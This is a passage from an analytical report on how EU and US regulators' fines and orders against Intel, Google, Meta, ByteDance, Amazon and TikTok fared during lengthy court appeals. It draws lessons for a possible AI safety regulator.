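The Commission's record looks better when measured by money. The four fines totaled about €9.3 billion, and about €6.8 billion (73%) remains if Intel's replacement fine stands. The Android fine accounts for most of the remaining amount, so if the Commission had lost that case, it would have kept less than a third of the original total.

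These four are also not typical, because most of the Commission's competition fines punish cartels, in which companies secretly agree on prices. Cartel members often confess in return for a lower fine, which leaves less to argue about in court. A regulator that has to prove the likely effects of a company's conduct, as an AI safety regulator often would, should expect results closer to those in the Intel and Google cases.

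### Who holds the money during the appeal

While challenging a fine in court, a company can either give the Commission a bank guarantee or pay provisionally and get the money back if it wins. Google gave guarantees, and Intel paid provisionally.

After the General Court annulled Intel's fine in January 2022, the Commission returned the money but refused to pay the default interest Intel wanted. The Court of Justice had held a year earlier that the Commission owes this interest when the courts annul a fine. The Express Tribune reported that Intel calculated its claim from 2009, using the European Central Bank's rate of 1.25% plus 3.5 percentage points for most of the period.

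Intel asked for €593 million, and in January 2025 the two sides settled for €515 million (Crofts, 2025, *Intel gets EUR515 million from EU Commission over annulled fine interest*). That is nearly half the original fine and more than twice the reduced fine that replaced it. Much of the settlement compensates Intel for being without its money for over 12 years, so not all of it is profit. But interest rates were close to zero for most of that time, and few safe investments would have paid as well.

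A guarantee avoids this risk for the authority but puts less pressure on the company, because the company can keep using the money. Either way, the company has to find the full amount, or a bank willing to back it, soon after the decision.

### What changed while the cases ran

The Commission's orders to change conduct applied at once. In 2009 it ordered Intel to end the infringement "immediately" and not to do anything equivalent. The ban on Intel's rebates remained in force for more than 12 years before the General Court found that the Commission had not proved its case. Interest can compensate a company for a fine it should not have paid, but not for the sales strategies it had to avoid.

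The order probably mattered less than this suggests. The rebates covered by the decision had ended by 2007, and Dell had been selling computers with AMD chips since 2006. In November 2009, Intel agreed to pay AMD $1.25 billion to settle their private disputes, and within days AMD withdrew its request to join the EU case. AMD then lost market share for years. It recovered after 2017, mainly because its processors improved, and the annulment of Intel's fine in 2022 contributed little.

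Google had 90 days to comply in both the Shopping and Android cases, or face further penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily worldwide turnover. In September 2017 it began letting rival comparison services bid for the shopping adverts at the top of its results. From October 2018 it let European phone makers license the Play Store without Search or Chrome for a fee, and it later let users choose a search engine when setting up a new phone.

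The Commission's orders changed Google's conduct years before the final judgments, but they had much less effect on the market. Google handled around nine in ten European searches when the Commission fined it over Android, and it still did when the General Court ruled in 2022. Rival comparison services complained that bidding against Google for space was no real remedy, and several had already lost most of their visitors by 2017. The Commission had little left to order in the AdSense case because Google had removed the disputed clauses in 2016.

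The long investigations are a large part of the problem. Intel's case took eight and a half years from AMD's complaint to the decision. (The EU has since tried to shorten this with the Digital Markets Act, which puts fixed duties on the largest platforms in advance.)

A final ruling against the company helps its rivals sue for damages, because national courts must accept the infringement as proved. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million over the conduct at issue in the Shopping case. Google said it would appeal.

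### FTC v. Meta: proving the case first

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, could not do what the European Commission did to Google. The FTC believed that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. To force Meta to sell them, the FTC had to sue and persuade a federal judge.

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020. Judge Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not explained in enough detail how it measured Meta's market share. The agency filed a more detailed complaint, and the six-week trial took place in spring 2025.

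On 18 November 2025 Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had argued that Meta dominated "personal social networking", a market of apps people use to keep up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Rosner and Jacobson (2025) explain in *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* that the agency failed to prove either that this was the right market or that Meta currently had monopoly power. By the time of the trial, Facebook users spent only about 17% of their time on the app looking at friends' posts, and Instagram users about 7%. Both apps mostly showed them videos from strangers, as TikTok does.

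The FTC appealed in January 2026, and the main issue is the word "currently." The agency argues that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*).

Under Boasberg's approach, an agency can lose a case because the market changes while it waits for a trial. The reason for this approach is that the FTC was seeking a future sale of Instagram and WhatsApp, and breaking up a company that no longer has a monopoly would do little for competition. EU courts avoid this problem when they review a fine because they judge the Commission's decision on the facts at the time it was adopted, so Google could not escape the Android fine by showing that phones had changed since 2018.

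Meta also did not have to change anything in the nearly five years between the lawsuit and the ruling, because it was under no order and had no fine to secure. The FTC had one advantage over the European Commission, since it could present its evidence through witnesses at trial and was not limited to the reasons in a written decision. But it had no decision to fall back on when it lost.

More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the FTC's appeal in June 2026, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The Washington Legal Foundation opposes the appeal in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026), objecting that the agency let the Instagram purchase through in 2012 and changed its mind eight years later. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled when the foundation filed its brief on 27 August.

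## ByteDance and the EU gatekeeper list

The European Commission took nine weeks to put TikTok on the Digital Markets Act's list of platforms that must follow special rules, compared with eight and a half years to decide that Intel had broken competition law. The Act, an EU law that has applied since May 2023, lets the Commission rely on numbers, such as 45 million monthly users, and the company has to show why the numbers are misleading. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, challenged the listing, lost in the General Court in July 2024, and was still waiting for a final ruling in October 2026.

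### How the thresholds work

In an ordinary competition case, the Commission has to define a market and prove that a company dominates it and has abused that position. EU legislators thought this process was too slow for digital markets and missed platforms that have a lot of power over other businesses without being legally dominant.

Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission designates companies as gatekeepers for particular services, such as an app store or a social network. A gatekeeper has a fixed set of duties. For example, it may not rank its own products above rivals' in search results, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

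A gatekeeper has to meet three requirements, all of them vague. Each comes with a numerical threshold, and the Commission may presume that a company that reaches the threshold meets the requirement:

| Requirement | Threshold | ByteDance's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states | Market value well above €75 billion, EU turnover below €7.5 billion, TikTok available in every member state |
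| The service is an important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 125 million users in 2022, and far more than 10,000 business users |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user figures reached in each of the last three years | Reached in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |

Companies must report their own figures to the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide. A company can hardly dispute numbers that it supplied itself. Intel, by contrast, spent years disputing a market estimate that the Commission had taken from a customer's spreadsheet.

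The company can still argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper despite its numbers. The Commission may reject these arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, it can open a market investigation, which should take about five months. Arguments about how to define the market or about the benefits of the company's conduct do not count, although they are a large part of an ordinary competition case.

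### Why ByteDance said the numbers were misleading

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. It argued that TikTok was a video-sharing service, not a social network, and that it had not reached the user figures for three years. The Commission disagreed and designated the company a gatekeeper on 5 September. ByteDance dropped both arguments when it sued. It accepted that it had reached every threshold but argued that it was still not a gatekeeper.

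ByteDance first argued that most of its market value came from China and that TikTok's EU business brought in less than 5% of its worldwide revenue. The judges replied that ByteDance could use money from anywhere in the world to expand in Europe, where TikTok was growing very quickly.

ByteDance also said TikTok was not an important gateway, because it lacked the connected services that Meta and Google have, and because its users were not locked in. Many "multi-home", meaning they use several competing services. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, while 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok.

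The General Court of the European Union found this unsurprising, since Facebook and Instagram had been in Europe for much longer. In ByteDance's own data, more than 65% of each network's users also used two others, so if multi-homing were enough to escape the Act, almost no social network would be a gatekeeper. The data also did not show how much time people spent on each app, and TikTok's users, especially young ones, spent more time there than on other networks. A business that wants to reach people on TikTok needs a TikTok account, however many other networks it uses.

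Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger without an entrenched position, because Meta and Google had copied its format with Reels and Shorts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) summarises the court's answer that TikTok was a challenger in 2018 but kept growing after Reels and Shorts appeared, and soon reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram.

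This was probably ByteDance's best argument. A newcomer that reaches half of Facebook's size in a few years is evidence that newcomers can succeed, and the Act aims in part to keep that possible. But the Act also covers companies that will foreseeably become entrenched, and ByteDance had little evidence that its growth would stop.

### How strong the evidence has to be

ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to force a market investigation. The judges held that the Act's words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" require more. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its numbers are misleading. It does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and its arguments need not be numerical, but they must relate directly to the thresholds.

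The company must also present its evidence on time. The judges held that the usual freedom to bring new evidence to court does not cover rebuttals under the Digital Markets Act, which requires companies to submit their arguments with their notification. ByteDance told the court that TikTok had only 5–10% of the combined users of nine platforms, but the court would not consider this figure because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission.

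The figure was weak in any case. It included YouTube, which the Commission treats as a different kind of service, and it added up the users of many overlapping networks, which makes each network look small.

The Commission had dismissed ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant because the company had reached the alternative threshold for market value. The judges held that this was an error of law, since low turnover could help a company's case in combination with other evidence. However, they would annul the decision only if the error could have changed the outcome. It could not have, because low turnover was not enough alone and ByteDance's other arguments about its impact on the EU market had all failed.

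The judges also said that the Commission had not fully answered ByteDance's argument about connected services. This did not matter either, because TikTok had grown quickly whether or not it had them. The judges rejected ByteDance's claims that the Commission had infringed its rights of defence and treated it unequally.

A presumption makes it easier for a regulator to defend a decision that contains mistakes like these. The EU courts annulled Intel's fine because the Commission's own analysis of the rebates contained errors. ByteDance could point to errors in the Commission's reply to its arguments, but the thresholds still supported the designation unless those arguments were strong.

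### Interim relief and the appeal

ByteDance asked the court to suspend the designation during the case, arguing that complying would expose strategic information about how TikTok profiles its users. The court's president refused on 9 February 2024 because ByteDance had not shown a real risk of such disclosure, and the gatekeeper duties started to apply in March.

To seek a faster procedure, ByteDance shortened its application and dropped some of its arguments, and the court agreed to the request. The judgment came eight months after ByteDance sued and ten months after the designation.

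The appeal has been much slower. ByteDance lodged it on 26 September 2024, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*. The Court of Justice did not hear the case until 12 May 2026, in a Grand Chamber of 15 judges. ByteDance said that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it outright, according to Crofts (2026) in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*.

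On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who gives the Court independent advice, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi disliked the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" but kept its standard. In Biondi's words, a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also added a protection for companies by saying that the Commission has to open a market investigation if their arguments are this strong.

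The Court had asked for advice on only part of the appeal. It does not have to follow the advice, and it had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

### Services that stayed off the list

Microsoft reached the thresholds with its search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge, but persuaded the Commission that neither was an important gateway. Microsoft's figures showed that Bing had 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge had 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. The Commission investigated both services, along with Apple's messaging service, iMessage, and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them.

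ByteDance cited Microsoft's case in court, but it had not given the Commission comparable data, and TikTok was far closer in size to its largest rivals. The Commission did leave ByteDance's advertising service, TikTok Ads, off the list in May 2024.

The standard is demanding, but companies have met it by giving the Commission good figures early rather than by winning in court later.

The Commission can also designate a service that is below the thresholds, after a market investigation. It did this with the iPad's operating system in April 2024.

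### Apple and Meta

Apple and Meta challenged designations that the Commission made on the same day as ByteDance's. Their cases did not go through the faster procedure:

| Service | First judgment | Time since designation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | July 2024 | 10 months | Upheld |
| Meta's Messenger | June 2026 | 2 years 9 months | Upheld |
| Meta's Marketplace | June 2026 | 2 years 9 months | Annulled |
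| Apple's App Store and iOS | July 2026 | 2 years 10 months | Upheld |

All of these were faster than Intel's first judgment, which took five years. But a case can take almost three years even when the Commission relies on a presumption. In Meta's case, the General Court (2026) held the hearing exactly a year before it gave judgment.

Companies still disputed what the Commission should count toward the thresholds. Meta wanted it to leave out Messenger users who also used Facebook. Apple treated its app stores for different devices as separate services, which might have left some of them too small to qualify. The court sided with the Commission both times. According to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026), the judges reasoned that all of Apple's stores served the same purpose, connecting developers with users. The court found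 Apple's claims about iMessage inadmissible, and Apple could still appeal.

The only designation that a court annulled was that of Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited how many items each user could list. This removed the criterion that the Commission had used to identify business users, but the Commission relied on data from the previous three years anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that this was an error of law and the Commission had given no concrete analysis of what the change meant.

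The victory made little practical difference. The Commission had already taken Marketplace off the list in April 2025 because the service no longer had enough business users (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper*, 2026).

The companies also dispute what the Act requires of them. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting what app developers could tell customers about offers outside the App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Apple was appealing its fine separately in July 2026, according to TMTPost's *欧盟法院驳回苹果上诉，维持App Store和iOS“看门人”认定*, and Meta said that it would appeal too. Apple has also sued over orders about how iPhones must work with other companies' devices. In these cases the Commission has to show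 what the company did and why that broke the rules, so it cannot rely on the thresholds.

### When a number misses the risk

The Act is meant to address businesses' dependence on a platform, but a user count measures size. At the May hearing, ByteDance's lawyers said a law written for entrenched companies was being applied to fast-growing challengers, Courthouse News reported. The Commission replied that TikTok's rapid growth was precisely why the law should apply, because regulators should act before a platform becomes too powerful to control.

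The Commission's reply is reasonable for a law that aims to prevent harm, but it could justify almost any threshold. It is more convincing alongside the Act's provisions that let the Commission exempt a service above the threshold, as it did with Bing, or include one below it, as it did with the iPad.

Schrepel's broader criticism is that the Act reverses the ordinary rules of proof in competition cases. The company has to meet a high standard to show that it is an exception, and it can use only the evidence it submitted at the start.

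This would be hard to defend if the Commission could fine a company just for being large. But a designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, so a mistake does less harm than in Intel's case. It still does some harm, because the company has to change its products while it waits for a judgment. Apple, for example, says the duties weaken its privacy and security protections (South China Morning Post, *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech*, 2026).

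The EU's AI Act also has a numerical presumption, based on the computing power used to train a model. Numbers like these go out of date as technology and products change. For example, Marketplace's listing limit made the Commission's data unreliable within weeks.

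## WhatsApp, Amazon and TikTok: data protection fines and orders

National regulators, rather than the European Commission, enforce the EU's main privacy law against companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, they can order a company to change how it uses personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million that year and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Courts have since confirmed that Amazon and TikTok broke the law, but by the summer of 2026 none of the three companies had had to pay.

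### How a cross-border decision is made

A messaging service with users in every EU country could in theory have to answer to every privacy regulator in Europe. The European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) has 47 of them, according to Mulcahy (2025) in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, an Irish High Court ruling. The number is this high because some countries, notably Germany, have more than one.

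The GDPR avoids this with a rule called the one-stop-shop. One lead authority handles a company's cross-border cases, normally the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on Meta, WhatsApp, LinkedIn and TikTok, and Luxembourg's regulator leads on Amazon. (OpenAI beat the Italian regulator in court on the question of which authority was in charge.)

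The lead authority can't decide alone, however:

1. It investigates, then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, such as those whose residents the company's conduct substantially affects.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
3. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and sends it round again. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, an EU body made up mainly of the heads of the national authorities.
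4. The Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month or two. If it misses that deadline, a simple majority is enough.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision in its own name and must follow the Board's ruling.

The company has to challenge the result in that country's own courts, as with any national regulator's decision. The national judge can examine every question of fact and law but cannot strike down the Board's ruling. A judge who thinks the ruling was unlawful has to refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

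### WhatsApp and the right to sue the Board

The DPC opened its investigation into WhatsApp in December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users. It wanted to know whether the company told people clearly enough what it did with their data. In December 2020 it circulated a draft with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million.

Several authorities objected, and the dispute went to the Board. In July 2021 the Board found infringements that were missing from the DPC's draft and told the DPC to increase the fine. The DPC announced the increased fine of €225 million in September. WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy notice that November, as the DPC had ordered, but it did not accept the fine.

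WhatsApp appealed against the DPC's decision in Ireland. It also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's ruling, since the Board was responsible for much of what WhatsApp objected to. The General Court dismissed the second case in December 2022 without considering whether the Board was right. It held that the Board's ruling was only a step toward the DPC's decision and did not directly concern WhatsApp, so the company could sue only in Ireland.

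The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 February 2026. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the court's reasoning, which has two parts.

The Board's ruling was open to challenge in court because it came from an EU body, bound the national authorities, and was the Board's final decision on the issues in dispute. It was not an intermediate step, because the Board had nothing left to decide on those issues.

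The ruling also directly concerned WhatsApp, although the Board had addressed it to the national authorities. Under EU law, a measure directly concerns a company if it changes the company's legal position and leaves no discretion to the officials who carry it out. The DPC had to find WhatsApp in breach of the provisions the Board had named, and no national authority could change that result.

This reasoning is most convincing for the findings of infringement. WhatsApp could not have persuaded the DPC to drop the extra findings that increased the fine, so it makes sense to let the company sue the Board, which made them. The reasoning is less convincing for the amount of the fine, because the Board did not fix the exact figure and the DPC still had some choice.

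The case then went back to the General Court, which has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules that the Board cited. By then, the parties had spent more than four years arguing over whether WhatsApp was allowed to sue.

Under the General Court's 2022 approach, a company could have brought a single case in Ireland, and the Irish judge could have referred any doubts about the Board's decision to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Companies now have two cases to run. A company that is entitled to challenge the Board directly must do so within two months, or it cannot later ask a national court to refer the same question to the Court of Justice. Any company that loses before the Board will therefore probably sue in Luxembourg at once, even if it would rather argue the matter in a national court.

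The ruling matters beyond WhatsApp. The Board also ordered the DPC to impose Ireland's largest GDPR fine, €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. The DPC had not included that fine in its draft.

Companies have been less successful when suing at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the Irish High Court rejected Meta's challenge to a preliminary draft decision that proposed a fine of up to €430 million, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). The inquiry began with a man's 2018 complaint that Facebook would not give him access to his data in its internal data warehouse, and eight years later the DPC had not reached a final decision.

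### Amazon and the question of fault

On 15 July 2021, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over how it used customers' data to target adverts, the largest fine under the GDPR at the time. Amazon had relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The CNPD found that this ground did not justify Amazon's use of the data, and that Amazon had not given people the information the GDPR requires. It ordered the company to correct both failings.

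Amazon appealed in October 2021. That December, a Luxembourg court suspended the order requiring Amazon to change its practices, after the company argued that complying would irreversibly damage its business and worsen the service for customers. The Administrative Tribunal, the court of first instance, upheld the whole decision on 18 March 2025. Amazon appealed again, which kept the decision suspended.

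On 12 March 2026 the higher court, the Administrative Court, annulled the fine because the CNPD had not assessed whether Amazon was at fault. The court agreed with the CNPD on almost everything else, including both breaches.

The GDPR tells regulators to consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they decide on a fine, but it does not say clearly whether they can fine a company for a breach that was neither. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that they cannot. The case, *Deutsche Wohnen*, concerned a German property company that had kept tenants' data for too long. A breach counts as intentional or negligent if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking.

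The CNPD had fined Amazon more than two years before that ruling. According to Foo, in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine*, the judges found that the CNPD had not asked whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, had not considered other sanctions, and had imposed the fine almost automatically. The case now goes back to the CNPD, which will have to assess both questions.

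The CNPD may well be able to impose a fine again, because the test for negligence is not very demanding. Amazon is a large company with specialist lawyers, and would struggle to argue that it could not have known the GDPR's rules on information. It has a better argument on legitimate interests, because the Court of Justice did not rule until July 2023, in a case about Facebook, that a social network could not use this ground to personalise adverts without consent. Amazon could say that its reading of the law was reasonable in 2021.

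A court can annul a decision for failing a test that no court had set out when the decision was made. When the Court of Justice interprets a law, it normally explains what the law has meant since it took effect, so its rulings also apply to older decisions that are still under appeal. The longer a case lasts, the more likely such a ruling is to affect it. The Commission had a similar problem with Intel, because the Court of Justice clarified the law on rebates eight years after the fine. A regulator can partly protect itself by recording findings that the law might later turn out to require, such as what the company knew and why a milder sanction would not have been enough.

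Amazon had nonetheless complied with the CNPD's order by the time of the hearing at the Administrative Court, so the judges held that this part of the dispute had become irrelevant. The CNPD says its action brought Amazon's advertising practices fully into line with the relevant rules. This is the regulator's own account, given just after it lost a record fine in the case, but the court did confirm that Amazon had complied.

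Amazon could lawfully have waited, because the order was still suspended. The sources on the case do not explain why it didn't. The 2023 ruling on Facebook may have been part of the reason, since it made Amazon's legitimate interests defence much harder to win.

### TikTok and the transfers to China

A company may send personal data out of the European Economic Area only if the data keeps protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission can certify that a country's laws meet this standard, but it has not done so for China. Without that certification, a company has to provide its own safeguards, usually standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. It also has to check that the other country's laws don't make those safeguards ineffective.

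TikTok stored its European users' data mainly in the United States and Singapore, but staff in China could open some of it remotely. The DPC treated this remote access as a transfer to China and was particularly worried that Chinese authorities could use national laws to make those staff hand over the data. According to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, TikTok admitted in 2025 that it had also stored a limited amount of European data on servers in China, after telling the DPC for years that it had not.

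The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021 and issued its decision on 30 April 2025. None of the other authorities objected to the draft, so the Board was not involved. The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers between July 2020 and May 2023. It added €45 million because TikTok had not properly told users about the transfers in its privacy policy until December 2022. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and bring its handling of the data into line with the GDPR, both within six months.

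TikTok appealed on 27 May 2025. Under Irish law, an appeal automatically suspends a GDPR fine until the court decides. It does not suspend an order to change conduct, so TikTok had to ask the High Court for a stay.

### The High Court's balance of harms

The hearing in October 2025 lasted four days. The DPC accepted, for the purposes of the hearing, that TikTok had raised serious doubts about the decision's validity. The two sides argued mainly about which test to use and what would happen if the transfers continued during the appeal.

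TikTok told the court that complying would cost it about $3 billion, according to The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025). It said it would have to move or dismiss staff in China and rebuild parts of its business, and that reversing these steps after a successful appeal would be just as disruptive. The DPC replied that TikTok's loss would be only financial, while the fundamental rights of its 159 million monthly users in Europe were at risk.

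Judge Rory Mulcahy granted the stay on 13 November. He agreed with the DPC that the losses were essentially financial, but doubted that TikTok could recover them. Irish law gives the DPC immunity from damages claims. A claim against the state for breaching EU law might avoid this immunity, but it would be hard to win, and TikTok might not be able to bring one at all if it won its appeal on purely Irish grounds, such as unfair procedure. Nobody could reliably estimate the losses either, since no company in the industry had been through anything similar.

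On the other side, he accepted that the risk to users' rights deserved very considerable weight, especially because many of them are young. But he did not think that it should settle the matter automatically, because then no company could ever get a stay in a privacy case. He gave several reasons for thinking that the risk was limited:

- The appeal could be heard by March 2026, about when the order was due to take effect, so the stay would probably be short.
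- The DPC had investigated for more than three and a half years without using the GDPR's urgent procedure.
- Its finding covered a period that ended in May 2023. TikTok had since introduced new security measures under a programme called Project Clover.
- Nobody disputed TikTok's evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked for its European users' data.
- TikTok's privacy policy had mentioned remote access from China since December 2022.

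The DPC had also found that TikTok failed to show the data was safe in China, not that the data was unsafe there. Mulcahy called this a "negative" finding and thought it was weaker evidence of immediate danger.

The DPC tried to strengthen its case with new evidence, including an expert's description of risks from malicious actors. Mulcahy refused to consider the new evidence, because the DPC could not justify immediate enforcement with reasons it had not relied on when it made the decision. An affidavit from the Board's chair, Anu Talus, did not help either. It consisted mostly of legal argument and her opinion that the court should refuse the stay.

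The DPC's best precedent was another Amazon case. In 2024 the Court of Justice refused to suspend Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its adverts under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The court accepted that Amazon would suffer serious and irreparable harm, but reasoned that a delay could hold back the aims of the whole law for years. Mulcahy thought TikTok's case was different, because a stay would affect one decision about one company and leave the rest of the GDPR working normally.

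He attached two conditions. TikTok had to do what it could to have the appeal heard by March 2026. It also had to tell all its users about the DPC's decision in clear and simple language, but could mention its appeal and the stay. He acknowledged that telling users would not make an unlawful transfer lawful, but thought the harm would be smaller if people who kept using TikTok knew what the DPC had found.

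This condition is an inexpensive way to protect people while a case runs, and courts could use it in other fields. But a warning helps only people who read it and are free to stop using the product, not others whom the product might harm.

### The Supreme Court's stricter test

The DPC appealed to Ireland's Supreme Court. It argued that its decision was really a joint decision of all the European authorities, so Irish judges should use the EU courts' test for suspending a measure, which requires urgency.

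On 30 April 2026 all five judges rejected this argument. The DPC had consulted the other authorities, but the decision was legally its own, so Irish procedure applied. The judges didn't refer the question to the Court of Justice, partly because, as Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports, they thought the answer was clear.

The DPC still got much of what it wanted, because the court made the Irish test harder to meet. The old test came from a 2012 case about deporting a family, where a decision affected only a few people. Judge Brian Murray, who wrote the leading judgment, held that a regulator's decision that protects a large number of people needs stronger protection. Matheson's *Raising the bar*, an analysis by an Irish law firm, sets out the new test in full. It differs from the High Court's approach in several ways:

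| Issue | High Court, November 2025 | Supreme Court, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How good the company's case must be | Arguable | Strong, meaning likely to succeed at trial, except in the most unusual circumstances |
| Costs that the company cannot recover | A major reason to grant a stay | A normal cost of business in a regulated industry, unless clearly out of proportion to the public interest |
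| Losses that are hard to calculate | A further reason to grant a stay | Irrelevant if the company has no realistic claim for damages |
| Risk to the people the law protects | Weighty, but limited in this case | A stay should rarely be granted if it would endanger their protection |

If a company does have a realistic prospect of damages, a court should rarely grant a stay, because the company can be compensated later.

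The Supreme Court left TikTok's stay in place without deciding whether TikTok had a strong case. The High Court had already heard the full appeal in March 2026 and was about to give judgment, so the Supreme Court saw little point in predicting the result. It allowed the DPC to ask Mulcahy to reconsider.

Murray did say that a stay would have been justified if TikTok's case had been strong enough. The order was not due to take effect until after the appeal hearing, and he did not consider the risk to users significant. He said that enforcing an order that a court later overturned would have an "immense" effect on TikTok, because it would disrupt the company's operations as well as cost it money.

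The result is therefore a poor guide to future cases. A company that asks for a stay soon after a decision, with a trial still a year or more away, will have to show that it is likely to win. Byrne Wallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* notes that Murray wanted judges to treat a stay in such cases as a "wholly exceptional" remedy.

The new test would probably help an AI safety regulator in Ireland, since a safety order also protects the public. But the regulator would still need evidence of a current risk. Murray and Mulcahy both sided with TikTok on the balance of harms because they thought the danger to users during the stay was small.

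### What the appeal decided

Mulcahy ruled on the transfers on 3 June 2026 and rejected most of TikTok's 11 grounds of appeal. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains how he dealt with the burden-of-proof argument.

TikTok said it only had to satisfy itself that the data was safe. Mulcahy thought this would be unworkable. If a company must assess another country's laws before sending data there, the assessment has to be good, and the regulator may check it. The DPC only had to find a gap in TikTok's assessment, not carry out its own study of Chinese law.

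He also upheld the finding about the privacy policy. TikTok had argued that the GDPR did not require it to name the countries receiving the data, and that listing them would make the policy less concise. But its December 2022 policy had named them in plain language.

The DPC lost on the orders because of two mistakes. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok had submitted, and it had concluded without explanation that Project Clover did not justify a different approach. Neither mistake affected the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but the DPC might have chosen different orders if it had considered the evidence properly. Mulcahy cancelled the orders and sent the question of what to order back to the DPC.

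So the stay had protected TikTok from spending a great deal of money on orders that did not stand. In hindsight, TikTok had a good case against them, though a judge in 2025 might not have thought so. Meanwhile, staff in China could still open European users' data, and the DPC may issue the same orders again with better reasons. On 30 June 2026 it said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to do so, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

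The TikTok case shows the advantage and the weakness of a rule that makes the company prove its product is safe. The DPC could defend its finding of a breach by pointing to gaps in TikTok's own analysis, which is much easier than proving what Chinese officials might do. But the same finding made it harder to enforce the ban straight away, because a judge could say that nobody had shown the data was in danger. If an AI law required developers to show that their models were safe, a regulator would probably find it easier to win on the breach, but it would need its own evidence to keep a model off the market during an appeal.

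The fine is still undecided. Mulcahy gave a second judgment on it on 30 June, and on 29 July he referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. The Irish case cannot finish until that court answers, which often takes more than a year.

### Billions imposed, millions collected

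By the time TikTok sued in 2025, the DPC had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines, of which companies had paid about €20 million, or roughly 0.5%. Most of the rest was still before the Irish courts. Many cases had no hearing date because judges were waiting for the Court of Justice to decide whether WhatsApp could sue the Board.

Ireland may still collect some of the unpaid fines. But Irish law gives companies little reason to hurry, because they don't have to pay while they appeal. They also don't have to provide the bank guarantee or provisional payment that the European Commission required from Google and Intel. If Ireland required a guarantee too, companies could still appeal but would gain less from delay.

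The cases are also slow to reach the main issues. The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024. Two years later, the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues in the company's challenge, according to *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (The Irish Times, 2026).

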